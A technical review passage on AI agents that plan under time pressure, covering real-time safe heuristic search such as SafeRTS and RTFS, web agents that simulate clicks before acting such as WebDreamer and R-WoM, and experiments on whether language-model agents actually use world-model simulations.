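Generating more pictures helped only when they were accurate enough. Uni-Plan checks each prediction by inferring which action came between the pictures before and after, and discards the prediction if that action differs from the one it was simulating. In a separate comparison on the block task, a wider search raised success from 27% to 63% with this check, but only from 23% to 25% without it. Sun and colleagues found that the check missed some errors, such as a block that disappeared from the predicted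 picture.

Agima's test environments do not penalize delay. Even in Pacman, the ghost moves only after the player does, so the agent can spend any amount of time drawing possible routes. If the ghost kept moving while the agent planned, half a minute of planning could be enough for it to catch the player.

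## Real-time search that reserves computation for safety

On a busy street, the harm done while an agent computes (*D* in the decision rule) can exceed the harm that planning prevents. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which read both text and images, by having them steer an agent along 36 routes through a simulated city. The agent had 3.3 collisions per trip when the city paused while the models decided, and 40.7 when it kept moving. About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened before the model had chosen its next action. Collisions during the agent's own movements also rose, from 3.3 to 6.4, probably because each action relied on an outdated image. The instructions for the moving city may also have contributed to the increase in collisions, because they encouraged shorter moves and therefore more stops to think.

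More reasoning made the problem worse. Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default slightly reduced collisions during movement, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but increased collisions during deliberation from 34.3 to 56.1. Between medium and higher effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 6 to 52 seconds per decision but gained only 19 centimetres of progress with each one.

A planner can avoid open-ended delays by fixing in advance how much it computes before each action. But it may then have to act before discovering that the action leads to a dead end. One remedy is to reserve part of that computation for checking that the agent can still avoid dead ends.

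### Dead ends just beyond the search

In *real-time heuristic search*, the planner must return the next action within a set time. According to *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2026), planners usually convert this time into a number of *expansions*. Expanding a state means generating every state reachable from it in one action, which takes one model call per available action. A planner that manages 100 expansions per second can expand ten states in a tenth of a second.

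A standard algorithm of this kind is LSS-LRTA* (Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A*). Starting from the agent's present state, it repeatedly expands the state with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, such as the straight-line distance. When the budget runs out, the states that the planner has generated but not yet expanded form the *frontier*. The planner then uses the frontier to correct *h* for the states behind it, so an agent in a cul-de-sac gradually learns that it has to go back. Finally, the agent commits to the path leading to the frontier state with the lowest *f*, and the process starts again.

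This procedure eventually succeeds if there are finitely many states and the agent can reach the goal from all of them. It may fail when there are dead ends, because it doesn't check what lies beyond the frontier.

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. In the first, a car drives on a grid and can change its speed in each direction by at most one square per step. A car moving six squares per step needs another 15 squares to stop (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). If the planner looks only two steps ahead at that speed, it covers 12 squares and misses a wall 14 squares away. On a straight, narrow track, the car can no longer avoid that wall. The estimate *h* adds to the danger because it favours states close to the goal, in which the car is often moving fast.

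In the second problem, which resembles the video game Frogger, the agent crosses a grid of moving obstacles with scattered bunkers where nothing can hit it. LSS-LRTA* failed in a significant share of runs on both problems, and even 1,000 expansions per action were not enough to keep the agent safe.

### How SafeRTS divides its computation

Cserna, Doyle and colleagues developed SafeRTS, an algorithm designed to ensure that the agent always has an escape route. The user supplies two functions. The *safety predicate* marks states as likely to be safe, meaning that the agent can probably still reach the goal from them. In the driving problem these are the states where the car is stationary, and in the traffic problem they are the bunkers. The *safety heuristic* estimates how many steps away the nearest such state is, using the car's speed or the distance to a bunker. A *safety proof* is a path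 from a state to one the predicate marks as safe.

Before each action, SafeRTS alternates between two searches. It first spends ten expansions looking for the goal, as LSS-LRTA* would. It then takes the most promising frontier state and spends up to ten expansions looking for a path from there to safety, guided by the safety heuristic. If it finds one, it records every state on the path as safe. If it doesn't, it abandons the attempt and doubles the allowance for both searches to 20, then 40 and so on, until an attempt succeeds and the allowance returns to ten. This prevents the planner from using its whole budget on one hopeless state, while still letting it attempt harder proofs. If every attempt uses up its allowance, a budget of 1,000 expansions is enough to try only six states.

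When the budget runs out, the planner also marks as safe every explored state that leads to a safe one. It then goes through the frontier in order of *f* until it finds a state whose path contains a safe state. The agent moves to the deepest safe state on that path. If the best path is eight steps long and the planner has shown only the first five to be safe, the agent takes five steps and plans again.

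If no path contains a safe state, the agent waits where it is and the planner continues the same search in the next round. The recurrent Sokoban network gained time in a similar way by walking in circles. If the environment does not allow waiting, the agent has no safe action left.

SafeRTS moves the agent only after finding an escape route, whereas the planners in earlier sections generally act unless a simulation reveals a problem. If SafeRTS misses an existing route, the agent loses time but does not crash. Therefore *q*, the share of harmful actions that planning exposes, is close to 1 as long as the world model and the safety predicate are correct. However, the agent also rejects some good actions, and up to half of the computation goes to safety instead of finding the goal.

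Precautions that took less computation did not work as well. One version of the algorithm only noted safe states that the search for the goal happened to generate. It did better than LSS-LRTA* but did not reliably keep the agent safe. Another searched up to ten steps in every direction for a safe state before searching for the goal. This was much safer than LSS-LRTA*, but it kept the car below ten squares per step and made it slow to reach the goal. SafeRTS had no failures when it committed to several steps at a time. In the traffic problem, it reached the goal almost as quickly as an agent following an optimal plan that took no time to compute.

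### Proving safety and proving a dead end

SafeRTS looks for safe states rather than dead ends because a single path is enough to prove that a state is safe, while proving that a state is a dead end requires showing that every continuation fails. Once a state is proven safe, every state that leads to it is also known to be safe. Finding a dead end shows nothing about the state before it until the planner has ruled out all the other actions there. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) conclude in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* that a test that recognises some safe states is more practical than one that recognises some dead ends.

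In the worst case, both proofs are as hard as the original planning problem. If the predicate marks only the goal as safe, proving safety means finding a complete solution. The method depends on having safe states nearby, such as a standstill that can be reached by braking for a few steps.

If an attempted safety proof runs out of budget, the planner still doesn't know whether the state is safe. If the planner instead exhausts every continuation without finding a safe state, it treats them all as dead ends and can store this result. In the 2019 experiments, storing known dead ends would have saved only 0.5% to 2.5% of expansions, too little to produce a statistically significant improvement. Cserna and colleagues expect a larger benefit in environments where the agent keeps returning to the same region.

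Other researchers have built detectors that recognise some dead ends directly. Cserna (2019) explains in *Real-Time Planning for Robots* that a planner can use such a detector to discard those states as soon as it generates them, but that the agent may still encounter dead ends unless the detector is perfect.

No real-time algorithm can keep an agent safe in every environment. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues prove this with a fork in a one-way road, where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. The branches look identical for one more state than the planner can expand before it must choose, so whichever branch it picks, there is a version of the road in which that branch leads to the dead end. Unlike in the Heaven or Hell problem, the world model contains enough information to tell which branch is safe, but the planner must choose before it can search that far.

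### What speed costs in Airspace

Cserna and colleagues designed a test problem called Airspace, in which higher speed brings more danger and more computation. An aircraft has to fly a fixed distance across a grid. At each step it climbs one level, descends one or keeps its altitude, and it moves forward by a number of squares equal to its altitude. Each square above altitude 1 has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle, and a collision is a dead end. The safety predicate marks altitudes 0 and 1 as safe because they contain no obstacles.

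Cserna and colleagues measured how hard it was to prove safety from every state in a grid 100,000 squares long. In the table, the chance of a collision follows from the obstacle density. The last column combines their figures to estimate how many expansions the planner needs to find one safe state, including failed attempts. This estimate assumes that the states the planner tries are typical of their altitude.

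| Altitude | Safe states | Chance of collision in one level step | Expansions, successful proof | Expansions, failed proof | Expansions per safe state found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 14% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 86% | 30% | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 13 | 51% | 49% | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 16 | 27% | 56% | 53 | 14 | 91 |
| 19 | 6% | 62% | 68 | 7 | about 180 |

Flying at altitude 19 is nearly twice as fast as flying at altitude 10, but finding a safe state takes about nine times as many expansions. Successful proofs that a state is safe take longer because the aircraft has further to descend and must steer around more obstacles. From altitude 19, the average escape route has 32 steps, although the safe altitudes are only 18 levels below. The planner also has to try more states before it finds a safe one.

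Failed proofs take fewer expansions than successful ones at every altitude in the table. Proving a dead end is often quick in Airspace, because all three of a fast aircraft's moves may be blocked within a few steps. Looking for safety has an advantage here because one success gives the aircraft somewhere to go, while a failure removes only one option.

The table also suggests how computation limits safe speed. Finding a safe state takes about 23 expansions on average at altitude 11 and about 30 at altitude 12, so a planner that can spend 25 expansions on safety before each action has enough, on average, for altitude 11 but not for altitude 12. A faster computer would let the aircraft fly higher, and therefore faster, while still finding a safe state. Speed would still be limited, since even an ideal agent with complete knowledge of the obstacles would average about 13.

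### Leaving the safety proofs until last

SafeRTS starts proving states safe while it is still exploring, but Cserna and colleagues show that it would do better to finish exploring first. If the shortest escape route from an explored state *x* passes through a frontier state *y*, the route from *y* is shorter, so *y* is easier to prove safe. Proving *y* safe also proves *x* safe, because *x* leads to *y*. If the escape route lies entirely within the explored region, the planner has already found it and needs no further expansions.

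As exploration continues, the frontier moves outwards and some escape routes get shorter. Proving the same set of states safe at the end therefore takes no more expansions than proving it earlier, and may take fewer. SafeRTS also wastes computation when it expands a state during a safety proof and then expands it again while exploring. A real-time planner can leave safety proofs until last because its budget is known in advance, unlike that of a planner that might have to stop at any moment.

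Cserna and colleagues used this order in a general scheme, the Real-time Framework for Safety (RTFS). The user chooses what fraction of the budget goes to exploration, and the rest goes to safety proofs. To compare it fairly with SafeRTS, they first tested RTFS-0, a version that splits the budget equally.

Both algorithms avoided dead ends in every test, so the results differ only in speed. In Airspace, RTFS-0 flew faster than SafeRTS, and its speed more quickly approached that of an idealised planner that could recognise every dead end. The traffic results were inconclusive. On the racetrack, RTFS-0 drove faster, but SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short or moderate. The proof covers only the number of expansions needed to establish safety, so it does not guarantee a shorter trip.

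Cserna and colleagues consider the racetrack unsuitable for comparing safe planners because one early turn can matter more than everything after it. The idealised planner's results support this, since it took up to 50 times as long to finish when given more time to plan each action. Still, the clearest evidence for RTFS comes from a problem that its own developers designed to limit the effect of any single decision.

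Cserna and colleagues also tested other settings in a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, where a planner with complete knowledge could average a speed of 70. Adjusting the search to favour deeper paths increased the average speed by up to 20%. Spending only 10% of the budget on exploration and 90% on safety also helped, because safety proofs from high altitudes are long. The two changes together doubled the speed. They do not recommend these settings for other problems, but the result shows that spending more computation on safety can make an agent faster.

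### What the guarantee assumes and how later work relaxes it

SafeRTS assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, including where every obstacle will move. The proof that it always reaches the goal also requires a finite number of states, a safe starting point and the ability to wait in any safe state. Finally, the agent must be able to reach the goal from every state that the predicate marks as safe. (The proof covers a slightly different rule for choosing where to go from the one in the main experiments.)

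The traffic problem does not meet all of these conditions. Some runs start in unsafe positions, and moving obstacles can trap an agent in a bunker indefinitely. The safety predicate must also suit the domain. Cserna treats a stopped car as safe in city driving, but notes that a car on a highway might need to pull over. In RT-Safe, even a stationary agent was not safe, since most collisions happened while the model was computing its next action.

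Some later planners handle moving obstacles better but keep other assumptions. In *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning* (Thomas, Ruml and Shimony, 2024), the planner has a strict deadline for choosing each action while obstacles move in continuous time, but it knows their future paths. *StochSIPP* (2026) allows some uncertainty about when a location or route will be safe, and the agent uses its sensors to resolve this uncertainty as it travels. The planner knows the probabilities in advance and lets the agent enter only places that the planner has certified as safe at the time of arrival. Thomas and Ruml extend the proofs that real-time planners reach their goals to more algorithms, but the results they build on assume that the agent can reach a goal from every state, which excludes dead ends.

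Cserna's planner for city driving, SafeTLP, discards its search and plans again in every round to allow for unexpected changes. It first finds a fast route to a point ahead without considering whether the car could stop there. It then works backwards along the route until it finds a position from which the car can brake safely. The car follows the fast route and keeps the braking plan in reserve, but a new plan usually replaces the old one before the car has to brake.

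The car will seldom carry out the reserve plan, so SafeTLP can include harder braking in it than passengers would normally find comfortable. At the test's top speed of 15 metres per second, stopping takes 75 metres at the highest comfortable rate and 51 metres at the harder one, so the car can keep its speed for another 24 metres. On a simplified 100-metre road, SafeTLP needed about a thousandth as many expansions as a planner that searched exhaustively for a complete plan ending in a stop. The car also drove faster on average with SafeTLP, though a less exhaustive planner would have been a harder test.

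An agent without a reliable model of its environment can learn to cope with delay, though without a guarantee of safety. Xu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on recorded trips in which every decision took three seconds. On two unfamiliar maps, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the untrained model. Both had the same delay, so the improvement came from choosing better actions.

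Waiting can also mean missing a deadline. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a truck backing towards it. The car should probably move first and plan the rest of its journey afterwards. The paper's planner can start an action before it has a complete plan, but this rules out every plan that begins differently, so a wrong choice is often fatal.

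The planner compares its estimated chance of success if it starts a particular action now with its chance if it keeps searching. These estimates are unreliable early on, so it acts only if the estimated gain from acting exceeds a threshold and it has explored at least ten states beyond that action. Coles and colleagues tested this on planning problems from a robot logistics competition, with one to three robots. Acting early solved many more problems when the simulated computer was slow, but the advantage shrank as the computer got faster. If the computer is fast enough to finish planning before the deadline, an agent that waits for a complete plan may do better, because it never commits early to an action that turns out to be a mistake.

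## Web agents that simulate a click before making it

A web agent operates a browser to carry out a person's instructions. Unlike the planners in the previous section, it does not know exactly what each action will do. It receives a screenshot or a text version of the current page, and a language model chooses what to click or type. The agent cannot see the site's code or database, so it may learn what a button does only by pressing it. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

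### Searching with real clicks

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that uses tree search, trying its options on the site itself. A language model proposes up to five actions, the agent tries each one, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the resulting pages. The search continues from the most promising page, up to five actions deep, and can examine up to 20 pages before the agent settles on the best one. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole website and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

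This works on VisualWebArena, a collection of test websites that researchers host themselves. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate there from 18.9% to 26.4%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the success rate rose with search depth, from 24.5% without search to 32% at depth one and 37% at depth five. Prediction errors cannot build up because every page in the search is real.

A live shop can't be reset, so if "place order" is among the five actions, the search places the order to see what happens, and the order remains when the agent goes back to try something else. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, mention creating an account and changing privacy settings as other examples from Amazon's site. Koh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping such actions out of the search, but the agent must then decide whether to place the order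 without the search's help.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) has its agent make real clicks but postpone the risky ones. The program flags any press of the Enter key as potentially destructive, along with most button clicks, except on buttons with harmless labels such as "search". After each action, it checks the browser's network traffic, because a request that sends or deletes data usually means a change on the server. If it detects such a change, the agent abandons all its earlier branches and starts a new search from the current page.

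Only about 37% of the flagged actions made a lasting change. The network check is more reliable, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Postponing a click lets the agent explore more of the site first but doesn't reveal what the click will do.

With GPT-4o, this agent solved 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a related set of test sites. On a subset of 155 tasks, adding plain tree search to an earlier version lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. Adding a way to recognise destructive actions did not change the rate. A new rule for choosing the next action, which, among other things, postpones destructive ones, raised it to 58.7%.

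### How WebDreamer chooses an action

Gu and colleagues replaced the website with a language model during planning. They introduced their agent, WebDreamer, in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. Before every real step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. GPT-4o reads a screenshot of the page and proposes several actions.
2. A second prompt tells it to discard actions that are very unlikely to help. It may keep just one if that one is clearly the best.
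3. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. GPT-4o reads each description and judges whether the task would be complete (1 point), on the right track (0.5) or neither (0). The program averages the points over several simulations and judgements.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, receives the real page that results, and starts again.

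In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

The I2A learned over millions of games how much to rely on its world model, whereas WebDreamer's scorer has only one sentence in its instructions warning that the predictions may be wrong.

The scoring scale does not distinguish harmful clicks from useless ones. If the model predicts that a click will buy the wrong camera, the click gets 0 points, the same as a click that does nothing. The agent also always takes the best of the remaining actions, so the simulation cannot change the decision when the second prompt leaves only one. If the agent is wrongly confident about "place order" and no other action remains, it will click the button even if the simulation predicts a mistake.

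### Results with the models of 2024

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent and with tree search, using GPT-4o throughout. They could run tree search only on VisualWebArena, because the other two benchmarks use live websites.

| | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search with real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26% | 37% | – |
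| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25% | – |
| Time per shopping task | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |
| Real steps per shopping task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |

The last two rows come from the shopping site in VisualWebArena. (A breakdown by site in the same paper gives WebDreamer 23.2% on VisualWebArena, a difference of one task.)

The gain on any one of these benchmarks could be due to chance. But across all three, WebDreamer solved 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent solved 88, a difference much less likely to be luck. On VisualWebArena, tree search solved only six more tasks than WebDreamer, too few to establish that tree search was better.

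Simulation added about 92 seconds but no real steps to each shopping task. The success rate rose from 19.3% to 26.3%, so each additional solved task took about 22 minutes of extra running time. Tree search reached 28.9%, but took about two hours of extra running time per additional solved task.

None of these benchmarks measures how much irreversible harm the agents avoided. Ordering the wrong product and getting lost in a menu both count as failures. WebDreamer failed 63 of the 100 tasks on Online-Mind2Web, and the results do not show how many of those failures left something for a user to undo. It takes far fewer real steps than tree search, so it has fewer chances to do damage, but it takes as many as the reactive agent. If it causes less harm than the reactive agent, it must do so by choosing better actions, and its higher success rate is only indirect evidence that it does.

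Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, to reduce the computation needed for simulation. They used 3.1 million examples, made by a program that clicked, typed and hovered more or less at random on web pages and another model that described how each page had changed. With predictions from Dreamer-7B, WebDreamer scored 21.9%, 35% and 24% on the three benchmarks, close to its results with GPT-4o. With the same model before this training, it scored 17.2%, 31% and 19.2%, which is no better than the reactive agent on two of the three. Random browsing probably rarely completes a purchase, since that takes an account and payment details, so Dreamer-7B may have learned least about the clicks where a mistake does the most harm.

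### Why one step ahead worked best

WebDreamer can also simulate more than one step ahead. After the model describes the page that an action would lead to, it proposes a next action based on that description and predicts the result. On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer beat the reactive agent when simulating one, two or three steps ahead, but it did best with one.

Errors build up over these rollouts as they do in other world models, but Gu and colleagues found a more specific cause. The model tended to propose whatever action the task seemed to need next, even when that action was not available on the page it had just predicted.

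Suppose an agent looking for a disk drive considers clicking "Office Products". At depth one, the model predicts a page of staplers and printer paper, which scores badly. At depth two, it may simulate clicking a disk drive that wasn't on the page it predicted, and then predict the drive's product page. The rollout that began with "Electronics" ends on the same product page. Both clicks now look like progress, so the agent can no longer use the scores to tell that "Electronics" is the better choice.

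A search with real clicks cannot make this mistake, because it chooses only from links that are actually on the page. This may be part of the reason looking further ahead helped Koh and colleagues but not WebDreamer. The problem doesn't arise in Sokoban either, because the player has the same few moves in every position.

For many irreversible clicks, simulating one step is enough. An order goes through as soon as the agent presses the button, so simulating the press first can reveal that the wrong item is in the cart, provided the simulation's description mentions it. A one-step simulation would probably miss harm that appears later, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription after a month.

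### Simulations that draw on tutorials

How well language models predict the next page depends a lot on the test. Chae and colleagues showed four models a page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on three models in *R-WoM*, and the models scored 77% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance in the first test and 81% in the second, so the newer models in the second test cannot account for the whole difference.

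The models did worse on whole procedures. Mei and colleagues asked them to write a complete plan for a task, and another model checked the plan against a tutorial for the program or website. Between 50% and 65% of the plans agreed with the tutorial. When the models could read retrieved tutorials first, 85% to 95% did. Some of this improvement comes from the test's design, because a plan copied from the right tutorial will agree with that tutorial.

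R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, brings such tutorials into the simulation. The agent turns the task into a search query, retrieves passages from a library of manuals and how-to guides, and has a language model rank them by relevance. The world model receives the best passages before it predicts each action's outcome. The world model writes each rollout in one pass, whereas WebDreamer alternates between proposing actions and predicting pages. R-WoM then ranks the rollouts against one another, which can separate two plausible futures that would both get 0.5 from WebDreamer's scorer.

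Mei and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, using tasks for which tutorials exist. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as both agent and world model, the results were:

| Method | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials or simulation | 59% | 29 million |
| Tutorials only | 60% | 31 million |
| WebDreamer | 62% | 205 million |
| R-WoM | 68% | 69 million |
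| R-WoM, adaptive version | 66% | 32 million |

Tutorials alone added about one point and WebDreamer's simulations added three, while R-WoM added nearly nine. R-WoM gained between eight and ten points with each of the three Claude models in this comparison, so the result is probably not luck. But R-WoM also changed how the agent simulates and ranks its options, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the tutorials. On WebArena, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tutorials without any simulation gave about two-thirds of R-WoM's gain.

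The tutorials also seem to have made deeper rollouts more useful. WebDreamer's success rate fell beyond depth two in these tests, while R-WoM's rose until about depth three and then fell.

R-WoM helped less where no official tutorial covered the task. Mei and colleagues had a language model write general instructions from about 2,000 recorded sessions on other tasks. With these instructions, R-WoM raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 45.8% to 49.3%. WebDreamer reached 46.4% with the same model, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it did slightly worse than the agent without simulation.

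The adaptive version in the table keeps most of the gain while using little more computation than an agent that never simulates. The agent proposes several actions only when it is stuck or an earlier action has failed. Otherwise it proposes one and takes it without simulating, which eliminates about 84% of the simulations with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This saves computation on routine steps, but the agent decides whether to simulate based on how uncertain it is, regardless of how much is at stake. If it is sure that a button only saves a draft, it will press the button without simulating the result, and unexpected irreversible results are most likely to happen when the agent is confident but wrong. Under the decision rule, the agent would simulate whenever the possible loss is large enough, even if it thinks a mistake is unlikely.

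### Testing what the simulations contribute

Li and colleagues note in their survey of text-based world models that, without retrieval or further training, a language model's simulations are limited to information already in the model. WebDreamer, for example, uses GPT-4o both to write predictions and to score them. If the predictions contain only information the model already has, it is unclear why including them should improve its choice.

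Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds household objects, heats, cools or cleans them, and puts them somewhere. They built a planner like WebDreamer's that looks one step ahead. A language model reads a short note about each possible action and rates the action from 1 to 9. They varied only the notes, which could contain the model's own simulation, neutral text of the same length, a statement of the action's purpose, or the true outcome, which they got by taking the action in a copy of the game.

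The first experiment used 1,590 separate decisions. Each offered four actions, one of which was impossible in the current position, and a conventional planning program worked out which was best. The second experiment used 134 complete games. The table gives the percentage of best choices in the first and of games won in the second, for the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B:

| Note beside each action | Qwen, decisions | Gemma, decisions | Qwen, games | Gemma, games |
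|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of the action | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| What the agent saw there before | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Own simulation | 85.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Own simulations, shuffled | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.1 | – |
| True outcome | 93.8 | 93.3 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

On single decisions, giving the scorer the true outcome of each action raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points across three models (the third was Llama-3.1-8B). Giving it the models' own simulations changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The scorer evidently used the simulations, because accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points when Chen and Chen attached each one to the wrong action.

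The simulations mattered most when they correctly predicted whether an action would work at all. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had succeeded. In one case, the agent was already standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed, but it predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 for the correct action, picking up the CD. Replacing the prediction with the true outcome, "Nothing happens", lowered the rating to 5.04.

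Qwen and Gemma described only about a quarter of the impossible actions as successes. But most of the failures they recognised involved actions the scorer had already ranked last, so the warnings added little new information.

The simulations did help over whole games. Qwen won 90.3% of games with them and 81.3% without notes. When it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in some new place, the object was there only 32% of the time, but that was twice the rate for a first visit without simulation. In one game, the agent without notes searched twelve shelves for a watch, later searched them again, and lost. With simulations, it moved on to more likely places and found the watch in a drawer.

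Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, without predicting anything, produced 6 of the 9 points of improvement. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mainly reminds the agent of what it already knows when it has to choose. Such a reminder matters little when the history is short and the choices are fixed. In a long game, the relevant observation may be many steps back, and the note puts it next to the action it concerns. Recalling an observation also requires no extra call to the language model, whereas simulation requires one for each action.

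Gemma's results are less favourable to this kind of planner. Simulation added 6 points to the version without notes, but a reactive Gemma agent, which took its first choice without any rating, won 77.6% of games. The rating step had lowered Gemma's win rate, and simulation recovered most but not all of that loss.

### Reconciling the two results

Gu and colleagues had run their own control experiment on shopping tasks, in which GPT-4o scored the proposed actions directly, without simulations. This version did a little better than the reactive agent but much worse than WebDreamer, and they concluded that simulation plays a crucial role.

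Chen and Chen object that this control removes both the predicted result and the text describing each action. Their whole-game results are consistent with the control's, since their agent also did better with simulations than without notes, but Chen and Chen explain the improvement differently. In ALFWorld, much of the benefit came from text that contained no prediction, and WebDreamer's control cannot rule out the same explanation on the web.

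The small world models give some evidence that the content of the predictions matters on websites too. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer gained nothing from the untrained 7B model's descriptions but improved by more than four points after the model was trained on real clicks. If any description of each action were enough, the untrained model should also have helped. The evidence is not conclusive, because misleading descriptions can cancel the benefit of having a description. In ALFWorld, for example, Llama's overoptimistic simulations lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by about 3 points.

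Chae and colleagues had found a similar gap between predicted and true results in web tasks. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% of the time when it could read the page each action actually led to. Web agents could therefore improve considerably if they had a source of better predictions. Repeating Chen and Chen's substitutions on websites would show how much of WebDreamer's gain comes from prediction. Chen and Chen tested only open models of up to 31 billion parameters, and only on ALFWorld, a fully predictable text game.

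### When the agent does not know what a click will do

Mistakes in ALFWorld do little harm. An impossible action wastes one step, and any other wrong action in the tests added about 1.5 steps on average. An agent that looks for the watch in the wrong place can look somewhere else, so predictions that were wrong two-thirds of the time could still improve its performance. The same predictions would offer almost no protection if every wrong guess were a non-refundable purchase.

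An agent might buy the wrong ticket because, by the time it reaches the payment page, it fails to use something it read several pages earlier, such as that the ticket is non-refundable. A simulation may bring the fact back in time, but so may a note repeating what the agent read, which takes much less computation. An agent might also buy the wrong ticket because it wrongly assumes that a button marked "Continue" leads to a page for reviewing the order, when the button actually charges the card. Its simulation will probably describe the review page, and the scorer will give the click a high score. Repeating the simulation will not help, because each run starts from the same false assumption.

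In ALFWorld, Chen and Chen asked three models to check whether an action was possible and then predict its result. This raised Qwen's accuracy on single decisions by only 1.3 points and did not improve accuracy for the other two.

Information from outside the agent helped more. Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it received simulations written by Qwen, but Gemma, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen, gained nothing from them. R-WoM's manuals and the recorded clicks used to train Dreamer-7B are also outside sources, though each helps only with the sites and actions it covers.

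A note giving the true outcome was the most useful kind for a single decision, but an agent on a live website cannot learn the true outcome of an irreversible click without making it. The agent can instead read the seller's refund terms, look up what the button does or ask the user. These steps take time but do not place the order.

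## Whether predicted harm changes what language-model agents do

A simulation prevents a mistake only if the agent runs it, the prediction reveals the harm, and the agent then chooses something better. If an agent can skip simulations or disregard their results, *q* in the decision rule has to be the share of harmful actions that simulation actually prevents, which is a product of three probabilities:

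*q* = P(the agent simulates) × P(the prediction reveals the harm) × P(the agent acts on it)

Each probability assumes that the previous condition holds. If an agent simulates before 50% of its harmful actions, the predictions reveal 80% of the harm, and the agent acts on 80% of the warnings, then *q* is 32%. In the earlier 50-step example, this agent survives about 50% of the time, compared with 36% without simulation and 82% when *q* is 80%.

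### An exact simulator that agents can ignore

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, largely removed the second obstacle by giving agents an exact copy of the environment as a world model. They tested nine vision-language models on Sokoban, FrozenLake (crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole), indoor navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. At each turn, the agent could carry out up to three actions for real, or try them in the copy and receive images of the result.

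There were three modes. In the first, the agents did not know that the simulator existed. In the second, they could use it whenever they wanted. In the third, their instructions told them to simulate actions before carrying them out. The table shows average success across the four tasks, and how many of the attempts in the optional mode included at least one simulation:

| Model | Attempts with simulation, if optional | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
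|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

The two Llama models simulated most often on average and still did worse with the simulator than without it. The GPT and Qwen models varied widely. A separate set of questions was about images, and its world model was a video generator instead of an exact copy. Five of the nine models used simulation in fewer than 1% of these cases, and GPT-5 never used it.

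Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved on average when they could simulate, and only by one or two percentage points. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Judging by the percentages, however, each game had only 64 levels, so GPT-5 went from solving four Sokoban levels to solving nine. In FrozenLake, the outcome changed on 16 levels, but GPT-5 had used the simulator on only 13, so at least three of the changes must have had another cause, such as random variation between runs.

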